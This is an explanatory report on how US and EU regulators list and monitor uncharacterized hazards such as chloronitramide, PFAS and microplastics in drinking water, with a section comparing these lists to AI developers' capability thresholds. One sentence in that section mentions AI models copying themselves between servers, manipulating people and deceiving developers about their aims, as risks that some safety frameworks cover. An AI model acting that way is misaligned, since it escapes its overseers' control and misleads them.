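# Watchlists for hazards not yet characterized, from drinking-water contaminants to new AI capabilities

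## Hazards that are suspected but not yet measured

A watchlist is a list of suspected hazards that a regulator or company studies or monitors without having set a legally binding limit, such as a maximum concentration of a substance in drinking water. Regulators in the United States and the European Union keep watchlists for water and chemicals. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to do something similar for abilities of their systems that might prove dangerous.

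Chloronitramide, a compound that forms in tap water, is a recent candidate for such a list. Utilities have disinfected drinking water for more than a century, mostly with chlorine, which also reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products. Epidemiologists have associated these by-products with bladder and colon cancer, low birth weight and miscarriage. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the most abundant ones, and after a 1998 rule many utilities switched to chloramines, compounds of chlorine and ammonia that form fewer of the regulated by-products. But chloramines break down on their own. In 1981 a doctoral student tracking chloramines with ultraviolet light reported interference from a compound nobody could identify, and chemists called it the "unidentified product" for the next forty years.

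The chloronitramide anion went unidentified until 2024, when Fairey, Laszakovits and colleagues described it in *Chloronitramide anion is a decomposition product of inorganic chloramines*. They used mass spectrometry to find its formula (one chlorine atom, two nitrogen, two oxygen), then made the compound by a separate route and confirmed its structure with two kinds of spectroscopy. Once they could measure it, they tested 40 samples from 10 US water systems that use chloramines and found it in every sample, at a median of 23 micrograms per liter and a maximum of 120. They found no measurable amount in three Swiss systems that use no chlorine-based disinfectant. More than 113 million people in the United States drink water treated with chloramines.

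No limit exists for chloronitramide, and nobody knows what dose is harmful. Fairey and colleagues ran it through an EPA program that predicts a chemical's toxicity from animal studies of similar chemicals, and it predicted possible effects in 84 categories, 13 of them in prenatal development. These predictions justify experiments but cannot replace them. Earlier toxicity studies of disinfected water probably missed the compound because researchers concentrate their samples with solvents and resins, and chloronitramide does not pass into the solvents or come off the resins it sticks to. Daniel McCurry, who wrote the commentary published alongside the paper, told Popular Science that "we have no idea yet how toxic" it is, or whether it is toxic at all, though the predictions suggest that it probably is.

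### Hazard, exposure and risk

Regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same in everyday speech. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm. Exposure is contact with it, including how much, how often and for how long. EPA's *Human Health Risk Assessment* defines risk as the likelihood that a given exposure has damaged or will damage someone's health. A bottle of concentrated acid is a serious hazard but a small risk while it stays sealed. A weak hazard in the water of 113 million people could cause a good deal of illness overall while adding almost nothing to any one person's risk. McCurry made roughly this point to Science News, saying the problem was perhaps worth worrying about across the population but probably not for an individual.

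The standard way of getting from hazard to risk comes from the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Congress asked for the study after a decade of quarrels over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. As the essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts, chemists had learned to detect substances at parts per billion, and federal agencies were producing wildly different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different statistical assumptions. The committee separated risk assessment (what is the harm, and how sure are we?) from risk management (what should we do about it?). It then divided assessment into four steps, which EPA still uses:

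- Hazard identification asks whether exposure to a chemical can cause a particular harm, such as cancer or birth defects. For chloronitramide the only evidence is the software's prediction.
- Dose-response assessment asks how the likelihood and severity of the harm change with the dose. For chloronitramide there are no data.
- Exposure assessment asks how much of the chemical people take in, how often and for how long. Here there is a start, from 10 water systems.
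- Risk characterization brings the other three together into a judgment about whether there is a risk and of what kind, with the assumptions and uncertainties stated. For chloronitramide nobody can do this yet.

The daily dose of a contaminant from drinking water is its concentration times the amount a person drinks, divided by body weight. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two liters a day at the median concentration takes in 46 micrograms of chloronitramide, or about 0.7 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. At the highest concentration in the survey, the dose would be about 3.4 micrograms per kilogram. For harms other than cancer, an assessor would normally divide the dose by a reference dose, the daily amount that toxicologists judge to be without appreciable risk over a lifetime. A result below 1 is reassuring, while one well above 1 is cause for concern. The dose of chloronitramide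 is roughly known, but there is no reference dose to divide it by, so assessors can't tell whether the result would be above or below 1.

Borrowing a number from a related chemical does not help. Fairey and colleagues note that chloronitramide may be present at higher concentrations than many by-products that already have limits, which makes it worth studying. Whether it is more dangerous than those by-products depends on its potency, which the dose-response step is meant to measure.

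Dose-response assessment is the most contested of the Red Book's four steps, even when experiments have been done. Toxicologists usually give animals high doses, because low doses would produce too few illnesses to count, and then extrapolate to the doses people get from drinking water. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 milligrams per kilogram per day gives tumors to an extra 10 percent of rats, and that people take in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram per day. If risk falls in a straight line to zero, the human dose, which is 10,000 times smaller, causes one extra cancer per 100,000 people. If the body can cope with doses below some threshold, and the human dose is under it, the dose causes none. In a population of 100 million, that is the difference between a thousand extra cancers and none, based on the same rat data. The Red Book did not settle which assumption to use, but it made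 it easier to see that someone was choosing one.

A hazard is "not yet characterized" when at least one of the first three steps is missing, so the fourth cannot be done. The remedy depends on which step is missing. Chloronitramide lacks a dose-response curve and most of its hazard identification, so it needs laboratory toxicology more than another survey of tap water. A pesticide, by contrast, can have many animal studies but no measurements from drinking water, in which case it needs monitoring. EPA's *Proposed Sixth Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule* (2026) lists 30 substances that utilities would measure between 2028 and 2030. Most are pesticides, solvents and industrial chemicals, and chloronitramide is not on the list.

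Sometimes the information exists but the people who need it cannot get it. Sorg (2026), in *EPA Won't Tell North Carolina What It Knows About a Chemical*, reports that the agency has not given the state crucial information it requested about a PFAS (one of the "forever chemicals") in the drinking water of a quarter of a million people. More research would not solve that problem. More often, nobody has the data. Frank Press, the National Research Council's chairman, wrote in the letter accompanying the Red Book that incomplete data was the basic problem in risk assessment and that reorganizing the agencies would not fix it.

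### On no list, on watch, or subject to a limit

At any moment a suspected hazard is in one of three states, and the by-products of water disinfection supply examples of all of them.

A substance is on no list when no regulator has named it for study and no limit applies to it. Sometimes this is because nobody has discovered it. A substance can also be detected but not identified, which makes it hard to regulate. For more than thirty years, chemists could reliably produce chloronitramide but knew it only as an unidentified peak on a chart.

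A substance is on watch when a regulator has named it but set no binding limit. The regulator may also be studying it or ordering others to measure it. Chloronitramide moved toward this status in April 2026, when EPA's *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List 6* (2026) included it in a group of 27 unregulated by-products. The document is a draft of the US list of unregulated contaminants considered for regulation. The list imposes no requirements on water utilities, and listing a substance does not mean that a limit will follow.

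A substance is subject to a limit when the law sets a number that somebody must keep to. Trihalomethanes and haloacetic acids, the two families of compounds that chlorine produces in the greatest quantity, are both subject to limits.

Chemists have identified an estimated 600 to 700 disinfection by-products over fifty years. Only 27 are on the draft list, a handful have limits, and most of the rest are on no list. Some of those are surely harmless, but a substance's absence from the lists doesn't show whether it is harmless or unexamined.

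In this report, "promotion" means moving a hazard from a watchlist to a status that carries a limit. Promotion can be reversed. In May 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the EPA proposed to rescind drinking-water rules for several PFAS that it had regulated under the previous administration.

Several other kinds of list resemble watchlists but serve different purposes. A risk register, such as the British government's National Risk Register, ranks known risks by likelihood and severity. That ranking requires at least a rough estimate of each risk, whereas a substance is usually on a watchlist because nobody can make such an estimate.

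A ban list forbids things outright, which can require less knowledge than setting a limit. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision of US food law, forbade the approval of any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose, so regulators could apply it after completing only the first of the Red Book's four steps. Critics objected to this, arguing that the doses given to rats were unrealistic. A regulator who wants to permit some amount of a substance has to say how much, which is hard without a dose-response curve.

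The most confusing case is a priority list whose entries already have standards. European water law has two official lists of chemicals of concern. Those on the list of priority substances have quality standards for surface water. Those on the EU watch list are still awaiting a decision, and member states must monitor them for a limited time to see whether a standard is needed.

### The same three states for AI capabilities

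A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that can do many kinds of work, from answering questions to writing software. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, so the label passes to new models every few months. Developers train a model as a whole rather than adding abilities one at a time, so they find out afterward what it can do, and some of its abilities may surprise them.

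A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, here usually something dangerous. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, evaluators may compare its answers with those of biology experts. They may also run an "uplift" trial, which measures how much better novices do at a relevant task with the model's help. A poor score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model lacks an ability, because a more persistent user might draw out what the testers missed.

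A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a company or a law requires safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft of the model or restrictions on what it will help with. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Most thresholds are verbal descriptions like this one, with no unit of measurement, so somebody has to judge whether test results meet them.

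Companies set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one and nine of those used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organization METR. The frameworks most often covered the dangers of help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some covered a model's ability to copy itself between servers and keep itself running, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive its developers about its aims.

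The three states also apply to AI capabilities, with small changes. An unlisted capability is a potentially dangerous ability that no safety framework or law names. A capability is on watch if a company or government has named it and is studying it, but no test result would require action. A capability has a threshold if a high enough test result requires the company to act.

The EPA sets one national limit for a substance, but each AI company writes its own framework, so the same ability can have a different status at different companies. In METR's survey, Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's did not list it among the threats they covered. Companies can also rewrite their thresholds, which are primarily commitments to themselves, although California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

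AI companies can also set a threshold before they have a good way to tell whether a model has reached it. Magic, an AI company, published illustrative danger levels for its models and committed to developing the detailed evaluations later. Water regulators, by contrast, generally need a laboratory method before they can enforce a limit. Setting the threshold first may be unavoidable with AI if the alternative is to wait for an ability to appear before starting to design the test.

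Capability evaluations mostly serve as hazard identification, the first step in the Red Book. They help establish that a model could contribute to some harm. Separate evidence is needed on how much harm a given level of ability would lead to and how many people would use it that way, and for most capabilities that evidence is thin. A capability can therefore have a threshold and still be poorly characterized, which is less common for a chemical with a binding limit.

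How do regulators handle a hazard between the first credible suspicion and a binding limit, and why is that interval so long? Could AI companies and lawmakers use a similar process for dangerous capabilities that no rule yet covers or provides a way to measure?

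## What puts a substance on a list, and what listing changes

The US Contaminant Candidate List dates from the 1996 amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act. The 1986 version of the act required EPA to regulate 25 more contaminants every three years, regardless of the danger they posed. The 1996 version replaced that quota with a list. Every five years, EPA must publish a list of contaminants that have no proposed or final national drinking-water regulation, are known or expected to occur in public water systems, and may need regulating. It must also identify those of greatest public health concern, with particular attention to infants, pregnant women, the elderly and other groups at higher risk.

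EPA has published five lists and a draft of a sixth. Only the third came out within five years of the one before it.

| List | Published | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First | March 1998 | 50 chemicals, 10 microbes or groups of microbes |
| Second | February 2005 | 51 contaminants |
| Third | October 2009 | 104 chemicals or chemical groups, 12 microbes |
| Fourth | November 2016 | 97 chemicals or chemical groups, 12 microbes |
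| Fifth | November 2022 | 66 chemicals, 3 chemical groups, 12 microbes |
| Sixth (draft) | April 2026 | 75 chemicals, 4 chemical groups, 9 microbes |

EPA carried the whole second list over from the first. It carried nearly all of the fourth over from the third and added two contaminants that members of the public had nominated.

The sixth list was due in November 2026, and EPA expected to sign the final version by November 17, according to its *CCL 6 Frequent Questions*. Public comment on the draft closed on June 5. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Announces Public Meetings to Discuss Draft Drinking Water Contaminant List* (2026) gives dates for five meetings of EPA's Science Advisory Board on the draft, the last on August 26. Walton (2026), in *Federal Water Tap, October 26, 2026*, reported that EPA's science advisers had commented on the regulatory process for drinking water. EPA does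 not appear to have issued the final list by early December, so the details below are from the draft.

### From 25,305 chemicals to 75

EPA starts by choosing databases, which determine the chemicals it considers. EPA's *Technical Support Document for the Draft Sixth Contaminant Candidate List (CCL 6)* (2026) describes four tests for a data source. A source must be relevant to US drinking water or human health, include an account of where its data came from, not duplicate a fuller source, and be in a public table that a computer can read. EPA assessed 121 new sources, and 18 passed. It rejected a Canadian water-quality dataset, for example, because none of the monitoring sites were relevant to US drinking water. With the sources kept from the fifth list, EPA had 20 on health effects and 41 on occurrence, together covering 25,305 chemicals, which EPA calls the "universe".

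The universe would have contained more than a million chemicals if EPA had used its CompTox Chemicals Dashboard, a database of chemical structures and properties, as a main source. EPA decided against this because there is very little data on most of the additional chemicals, and the next step depends on data.

EPA next scores each chemical, using a computer program that looks for 33 kinds of information and awards points for what it finds. Twenty kinds concern health effects, such as a cancer classification, a reference dose or the lowest dose that harmed laboratory animals. The other 13 concern occurrence. Detection in treated tap water is the most direct evidence, but EPA also gives points for detection in rivers and groundwater, reported releases to the environment, and the quantity manufactured. EPA interprets the words "known or anticipated to occur" broadly, so a chemical made in bulk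 can earn points before anyone has tested drinking water for it.

The program adds up the points to get the chemical's screening score. Because the score uses only the data that exist, a low score can mean that a chemical is rare and fairly harmless, or that nobody has studied it. Counting production volumes helps with chemicals that nobody has looked for in water, but not with those that nobody has tested for toxicity. The scoring therefore works best for hazards that researchers have already partly characterized.

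One of the more informative numbers in the process is the hazard quotient, which is the ratio of dose to reference dose restated in terms of concentrations:

hazard quotient = concentration in water ÷ health-based concentration

For an imaginary solvent with a reference dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, a 70-kilogram adult could take in 0.07 milligrams a day. If that adult drinks two liters of water a day, and the assessor assumes that a fifth of the exposure comes from water and the rest from food and air, the health-based concentration is 7 micrograms per liter. Dividing the measured concentration by 7 gives a quotient of 0.5 for water with 3.5 micrograms per liter and 2 for water with 14. EPA can calculate the quotient only for chemicals with both a toxicity value and a measured concentration.

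The 274 highest-scoring chemicals made up the preliminary list. EPA then removed 34 of them. Nine were the subject of recent regulatory determinations or other pending action, and 25 were pesticides that are no longer registered, have no other reported use and break down quickly. Another 27 went into chemical groups that EPA had decided to list as single entries. That left 213 chemicals for people to examine one by one.

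Teams of EPA scientists did this from standardized information sheets, without seeing the screening scores. Hiding the scores meant that the scientists' recommendations could serve as a check on the points system. EPA fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability *p* of a recommendation to list changes with the score *S*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bS))

Here *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the recommendations. If *b* is positive, chemicals with higher scores are more likely to be recommended. The low end of the curve matters most, because if the scientists rarely recommended chemicals with scores just above the cutoff, EPA probably lost few good candidates below it. This check is limited because the scientists and the program were working largely from the same data, so the scientists never saw chemicals that scored low because nobody had studied them.

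EPA added a step for the sixth list. It reviewed twelve chemicals that the scientists had recommended but that it had previously decided not to regulate. It removed nine of them after finding that nothing learned since those decisions pointed to a greater danger. That left 75 individual chemicals, about 0.3 percent of the universe of chemicals considered.

EPA evaluates microbes through a separate process that relies more on harm that has already happened. It narrowed the known human pathogens to 36 that might spread through drinking water, then scored those on outbreaks, occurrence and health risk. In choosing the final nine, it gave the most weight to confirmed outbreaks in US public water systems.

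### Nominations and expert advice

Anyone can nominate a contaminant. EPA asked for nominations in February 2023 and received eleven: six chemicals or chemical groups (lithium, manganese, microplastics, perchlorate, PFAS and estrogenic pharmaceutical waste) and five microbes or groups of microbes. A nominated chemical normally goes onto the preliminary list whatever score the computer program gives it, but scientists still review it. EPA also responded to the nomination of estrogenic compounds by changing the scoring to give points to chemicals that had been active in tests on the estrogen receptor.

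Microplastics were added to the draft by this route. The nomination included three papers, one of which reported microplastics in human placentas. The Science Advisory Board, in its review of the fifth list, had already encouraged EPA to consider microplastics.

EPA's own specialists in disinfection by-products recommended chloronitramide and three other by-products for the sixth list, and the agency added all four to the by-products group. The scoring could hardly have found chloronitramide, because EPA's health data ran only to July 2023 and its occurrence data to December 2023, before chemists had identified the compound. If EPA had relied on scoring alone, it would have had to wait for the next cycle to list chloronitramide.

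### What listing changes in the United States

The Contaminant Candidate List imposes no duties on water utilities or on the companies that make or release the listed substances. A manufacturer of a listed solvent can sell as much of it as before, and does not have to tell anyone that the solvent is on the list.

Listing does affect EPA's own agenda. The agency uses the list to decide which research to pay for, and it considers listed contaminants when it chooses up to 30 for utilities to measure under its monitoring rules. It also has to make a regulatory determination, a formal decision whether to regulate, on at least five listed contaminants every five years. To decide in favor of regulating, EPA must find that:

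- the contaminant may harm people's health;
- it occurs, or is substantially likely to occur, in public water systems often enough and at high enough levels to be a public health concern;
- in the sole judgment of the EPA administrator, regulating it would present a meaningful opportunity to reduce the risk.

EPA starts writing a regulation if the determination is positive and otherwise takes no further action until new evidence turns up. EPA's *Drinking Water Contaminant Candidate List (CCL) and Regulatory Determination* records final determinations on nine contaminants from the fifth list in March 2026, more than the five the law requires every five years. At the legal minimum, EPA would need 88 years to get through the 88 entries on the draft sixth list, even counting each chemical group as one.

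The Safe Drinking Water Act allows EPA to regulate a contaminant that has never been on the list, provided that it makes the same three findings. Listing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation. The act also bars court challenges to EPA's choice of what to list, which makes some sense because listing a contaminant changes little.

Few listed substances have later received limits. *EPA’s “Historic Action” to Curb Microplastics in Drinking Water Meaningless* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, counts 209 chemicals or chemical groups on the lists since 1998. Two of them, the PFAS chemicals PFOA and PFOS, have led to final regulations. Utilities do not yet have to meet those two limits, so the group counts zero list-based regulations in effect.

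Judging the list by this count is a little harsh, because the count leaves out the other PFAS whose rules EPA now proposes to rescind. A candidate list should also include substances that turn out not to matter, since EPA is supposed to list them before it knows whether they do. A negative determination after a proper investigation is a useful result. But two in 28 years is very few, and most listed substances never get a determination of either kind.

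Listing a contaminant does not guarantee that utilities will have to test for it. EPA called its listing of microplastics historic, but a few months later it proposed a monitoring rule that would not require utilities to test for microplastics or pharmaceuticals for the next five years, according to SEJ's *After Bold Pledge, EPA Shelves Microplastics Testing In Drinking Water* (2026). The attorneys general of 14 states and the District of Columbia had asked for that testing in *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), where they praised the listing but called monitoring the "necessary step" that should come next.

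Companies may still react to a listing before the law requires anything. In *EPA Places Microplastics, PFAS, Pharmaceuticals, and DBPs on Draft Sixth Contaminant Candidate List* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients that the listing of microplastics and pharmaceuticals signals a growing risk of regulation and lawsuits. It suggested they consider assessing their supply chains and whether they have anything to disclose to investors. Law firms have an interest in finding such risks, and it is hard to know how many companies change what they do in response to a listing.

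### The EU's candidate list has immediate effects

The European Union has a list with a similar name that works quite differently. REACH, its main chemicals law, provides for a candidate list of "substances of very high concern". The European Chemicals Agency published the first 15 entries in October 2008, and the list had about 250 by the end of 2025.

Under REACH, a substance qualifies for listing if it is known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic mutations or harm to reproduction. It also qualifies if it is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning that it breaks down slowly, builds up in living things and poisons them. A substance that is *very* persistent and *very* bioaccumulative qualifies without evidence that it is toxic. In fresh water, a substance is very persistent if more than half of it remains after 60 days. It is very bioaccumulative if its concentration in fish or other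 aquatic species is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. Other substances can qualify case by case if there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects that give rise to "an equivalent level of concern", as there is for some hormone disruptors.

These are properties of the substance. A member state proposing a substance does not have to show that anyone is exposed to it, whereas EPA needs some reason to expect a contaminant in tap water. In the Red Book's terms, the European list rests mainly on hazard identification. The member state, or the chemicals agency acting for the European Commission, writes a dossier, and the public has 45 days to comment. If there are substantive objections, a committee of member-state experts must agree unanimously, and if it cannot, the Commission decides.

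From the day of listing, anyone who supplies an object containing more than 0.1 percent of the substance by weight must give business customers enough information to use it safely, including at least the name of the substance. Consumers who ask must get the same information free of charge within 45 days. With some exceptions, producers and importers must notify the chemicals agency within six months if their objects contain more than 0.1 percent of the substance and the amount in those objects totals more than one tonne a year. Since January 2021, separate waste legislation has required suppliers to enter such objects in a public database, with no minimum tonnage.

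Whether a product exceeds the 0.1 percent threshold depends on what counts as the object. Suppose a 15-kilogram bicycle has 100 grams of rubber grips, and 5 percent of their weight is a listed plasticizer. The bicycle contains 5 grams of the plasticizer, or 0.03 percent of its weight, which is under the threshold. But the concentration in the grips is fifty times the threshold. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the threshold applies to each component that was an object in its own right before assembly, so the bicycle's seller has to disclose the plasticizer.

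The 0.1 percent threshold triggers a duty to inform and is not a safety limit. A company can go on selling grips with 5 percent plasticizer as long as it tells people. A ban comes later, if at all. If the Commission moves the substance to a separate authorization list, companies need permission to use it after a set date. In the terms used earlier, a substance on the European candidate list is still on watch, but listing already puts a burden on companies. Some look for substitutes as soon as a substance is listed because they do not want to answer the letters.

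These duties depend on enforcement. In a project reported in 2019, inspectors in several European countries checked consumer and industrial products and found that most suppliers of products containing listed substances above the threshold had not given their customers the required information. A consumer also has to know that the right exists. Even so, the European list requires someone other than the regulator to collect and pass on information, and the American list does not.

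### What counts as one entry

EPA's databases had separate identifiers for lithium, lithium ions and lithium chloride. Toxicologists mostly dose animals with lithium chloride, while water laboratories report plain lithium. If EPA had not merged the entries, the health and occurrence data would have been filed under different names, and neither entry would have had the full score. EPA merged them because all lithium salts release the same ion in water. It did the same for some other salts but said it could not find every case among 25,000 chemicals.

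Merging salts is uncontroversial. The draft sixth list goes much further with its four groups, and AMWA, an association of large water utilities, points out that these represent tens of thousands of individual chemicals. EPA drew the boundary of each group differently:

- The disinfection by-products are a closed list of 27 named substances or classes. A newly discovered by-product is outside the group until somebody adds it.
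- PFAS are a group by structure. A chemical belongs if its molecule contains any of three arrangements of carbon and fluorine, whether or not anyone has studied it or even made it yet. The group leaves out PFAS that already have national limits when EPA publishes the final list.
- Pharmaceuticals are a group by use, covering everything that US food and drug law defines as a drug.
- Microplastics are a group by material and size. The attorneys general describe them as plastic particles from about 5 millimeters down to about 1 nanometer, a range in which the largest are five million times as wide as the smallest.

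A group defined by structure automatically covers new chemicals, but which ones it covers depends on the definition. The most common of EPA's three structural arrangements for PFAS requires two neighboring carbon atoms that both carry fluorine. Trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent compound that European laboratories find widely in water, has only one fluorinated carbon and fits none of the three. It does count as a PFAS under a broader definition, published by the OECD in 2021, which requires only one fully fluorinated carbon.

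Groups defined by use or material pose a different problem because their members may have little in common toxicologically. A painkiller, a chemotherapy drug and a contraceptive hormone act on the body in unrelated ways, so a study of one is almost no help in assessing the others. The scoring had identified 15 individual pharmaceuticals as deserving a closer look, but EPA put all 15 into the group, where they have no more prominence than any other drug.

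EPA says it does not know which sizes, shapes or polymers of microplastics do the most harm. It also says it needs a validated method for measuring them in drinking water, and needs to understand how they behave in mixtures and where they all come from. Listing microplastics as a group is a way to request that research. EPA could not set a limit for the group as it stands, because it does not know what dose to set and has no way to measure compliance. EPA says that listing a group does not commit it to regulating the whole group.

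### Limits for a sum of chemicals

The EU has extended the family approach to binding limits. Its Drinking Water Directive, revised in 2020, sets 0.1 micrograms per liter for the sum of 20 named PFAS and 0.5 micrograms per liter for the total of all PFAS. Member states can use either limit or both. A laboratory measures the 20 chemicals separately and adds up the results. The broader total is harder to measure because no laboratory can test for thousands of PFAS individually. Chemists need methods that measure a property many PFAS share, such as the amount of fluorine bound in organic molecules.

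A plain sum treats every member as equally dangerous. Consider two PFAS, PFBS and PFNA, and two samples of water, one with 60 nanograms per liter of PFBS and the other with 60 of PFNA. Both pass the limit for the sum of 20, which is 100 nanograms per liter. But toxicologists think that PFNA is far more potent. For rivers and lakes, the European Commission proposed in 2022 a weighted sum of 24 PFAS:

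total = (weight₁ × concentration₁) + (weight₂ × concentration₂) + …

Each weight is an estimate of the chemical's potency compared with PFOA, which has a weight of 1. PFBS has a weight of 0.001 and PFNA a weight of 10. The first sample is then equivalent to 0.06 nanograms of PFOA per liter and the second to 600, while the proposed standard was 4.4. The weighted sum is better if the weights are right. But the weights come mostly from studies of liver effects in rats, and many PFAS have no such studies, so anyone using this method has to guess the weights for those chemicals or leave them out.

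### From one flame retardant to the next

The main reason to consider chemical families is "regrettable substitution", in which companies replace a restricted chemical with a close relative that has similar problems.

DecaBDE is a flame retardant that manufacturers added to the plastic casings of televisions, to wiring and to textiles. Each molecule contains ten bromine atoms, which break away in a fire and interfere with the reactions that keep a flame going. But the molecule is extremely stable at ordinary temperatures, and some of its breakdown products are more toxic and accumulate more readily than decaBDE itself. The EU put it on the candidate list in December 2012 and banned it from most new products from March 2019.

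Many manufacturers replaced decaBDE with DBDPE. Both molecules have two benzene rings and ten bromine atoms, but DBDPE has a chain of two carbon atoms between the rings instead of an oxygen atom. It performs almost the same in plastic, and a factory could often switch without changing much else. DBDPE also turned out to be very persistent and very bioaccumulative, and the EU put it on the candidate list in November 2025, almost thirteen years after listing decaBDE.

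This can happen without anyone behaving badly. A manufacturer needs a replacement that does the same job in the same machines, and the closest chemical relative is usually the cheapest to adopt. The features that make the chemical useful, here a stable molecule loaded with bromine, are often the ones that make it a problem. The replacement also tends to look safer because fewer people have studied it. And because the restriction names decaBDE, it doesn't cover DBDPE, so regulators have to start again with a new dossier. Replacements are not always this bad, and there is less evidence that DBDPE is directly toxic than there is for decaBDE. The EU listed DBDPE because it persists and accumulates, and a chemist comparing the two structures could have guessed that they would persist in a similar way.

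### Whether to list whole families

If the EU had listed highly brominated compounds of this type as a family in 2012, suppliers of DBDPE would have had to disclose it from the start. Manufacturers might then have chosen something less similar, and their customers would at least have known what they were buying. Supporters of group listing also argue that one-by-one assessment cannot keep up. Companies have made and used more than 4,000 PFAS since the 1940s, and EPA notes that there is hardly any data on most of them. At the legal minimum of one determination a year, EPA would need more than 4,000 years to decide on them all. Supporters also argue that only a group rule can account for the fact that people drink PFAS as a mixture. Ten chemicals that act on the liver in the same way can do harm together even if each is below its own safe level.

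Chemical manufacturers object that members of a family can differ greatly. The European weights for PFBS and PFNA differ by a factor of 10,000, and some PFAS are solid plastics whose molecules are too large for the body to absorb easily. Treating them alike penalizes a company that has developed a safer member of the family, which weakens the incentive to develop one. Inferring one chemical's toxicity from another's works when both do harm in the same way, but a scientific objection is that small changes in a molecule sometimes change its effects a great deal.

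Another complaint, shared by some people who want more regulation and some who want less, is that listing a very large group sets no priorities. If everything that counts as a drug is on the list, EPA still has to decide which drugs to study. A broad entry can also make the agency appear to be acting on thousands of chemicals without committing it to any specific action.

Much of this disagreement is about which property matters. Persistence is a good reason to list PFAS as a family, because nearly all of them either persist or break down into others that do, and a pollutant that stays in the water for generations is hard to deal with if it later proves toxic. But the doses at which PFAS are toxic vary too much for a single threshold to cover the family. Pharmaceuticals do not even share persistence, so the case for listing them together is much weaker.

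The right size for an entry also depends on what listing does. A mistaken inclusion on the American list costs companies little, so EPA can list broad groups, which make it less likely to miss a substitute. Under REACH, every company that sells an object containing a listed substance has to know it is there, so a group without clear boundaries would create duties that many companies could not carry out. A binding limit is more demanding still, because laboratories have to be able to measure whatever it covers. It would be reasonable to start with a broad family and divide it as evidence comes in, as long as someone is collecting that evidence. That has not happened for most of the PFAS on the American list, and the draft entry for microplastics did not require anyone to measure them.

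## Monitoring before there is a limit

EPA orders utilities to measure contaminants under a separate program, the Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule. Like the Contaminant Candidate List, it dates from the 1996 amendments. Every five years EPA issues a new monitoring list, taken mostly from the Contaminant Candidate List. The law limits each monitoring list to 30 contaminants, according to EPA's *The Third Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule (UCMR 3)* (2017). Most of the draft sixth Contaminant Candidate List will therefore go unmeasured in any one cycle.

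### Who samples and who pays

Every water system that serves more than 10,000 people has to take part in EPA's monitoring of unregulated contaminants. In 2018 Congress added systems serving 3,300 to 10,000 people, provided that EPA has the money and laboratories have the capacity. Under its *Fifth Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule*, EPA draws a random sample of 800 systems that serve fewer than 3,300 people. A school with its own water supply counts as a system, but a private well does not.

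Large systems pay for their own tests, and EPA pays the laboratory costs of systems that serve 10,000 people or fewer. In the fifth round, which ran from 2023 to 2025, each system sampled over a 12-month period. Systems using rivers or lakes took four samples at each location, and those using groundwater took two.

The laboratory has 90 days to report a result, and the utility then has 30 days to review it. EPA publishes the data roughly every quarter, and anyone can look up a particular water system online. Utilities have 12 months after learning their results to tell customers that the results are available, and most must also include the average and range of anything they detected in their annual water quality report. The monitoring rule does not require a utility to do anything else about what it finds, although some states have their own rules.

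### Why the test has to exist first

Results from thousands of water systems are comparable only if the laboratories all measure the same way. EPA therefore specifies a test method for each contaminant and accepts results only from laboratories it has approved. Approval depends partly on how well a laboratory analyzes test samples.

The availability of test methods affects which contaminants EPA chooses. The fourth round needed eleven methods to cover 30 contaminants (EPA, 2016). The fifth needed only three, because 29 of its 30 contaminants were PFAS that two existing methods could measure, according to an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site. Once a laboratory is running one of those methods, testing for another PFAS that the method covers adds little work. EPA cannot include a contaminant that has no method. That is part of the difficulty with microplastics, for which even sampling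 is not yet standardized, according to WaterWorld's *What PFAS Taught Us About Preparing for the Next Emerging Contaminant*.

EPA also sets a reporting level for each contaminant, which is the lowest concentration that laboratories may report. To set it, EPA has several laboratories run the method, then estimates with 95 percent confidence the concentration that at least 75 percent of laboratories nationwide could measure reliably. Some laboratories can measure lower concentrations, but EPA records those results only as below the reporting level. The level is based entirely on what ordinary laboratories can measure, not on health effects.

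### What the fifth round found

EPA released the last of the fifth-round data on August 27, 2026. Water Online's *EPA Releases Final UCMR 5 Drinking Water Data For PFAS And Lithium* (2026) reports just under 2 million results from more than 10,000 water systems. EPA estimates from these results that 7.8 percent of systems would have a yearly average above the limit of 4.0 nanograms per liter for either PFOA or PFOS.

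EPA's *The Fifth Unregulated Contaminant Monitoring Rule (UCMR 5) Data Summary* (2025) covers about 89 percent of the data, and the overall pattern did not change much afterward. Large systems were more likely to exceed a limit. Of those serving more than 10,000 people, 15.3 percent had an average above at least one of the PFAS limits that EPA set in 2024, compared with 7.8 percent of those serving fewer than 3,300. NRDC (2026), an environmental campaign group, counts over 80 million people whose water system had at least one PFAS above a current limit. Some of them may not drink the contaminated water, since a large system may have many wells or treatment plants.

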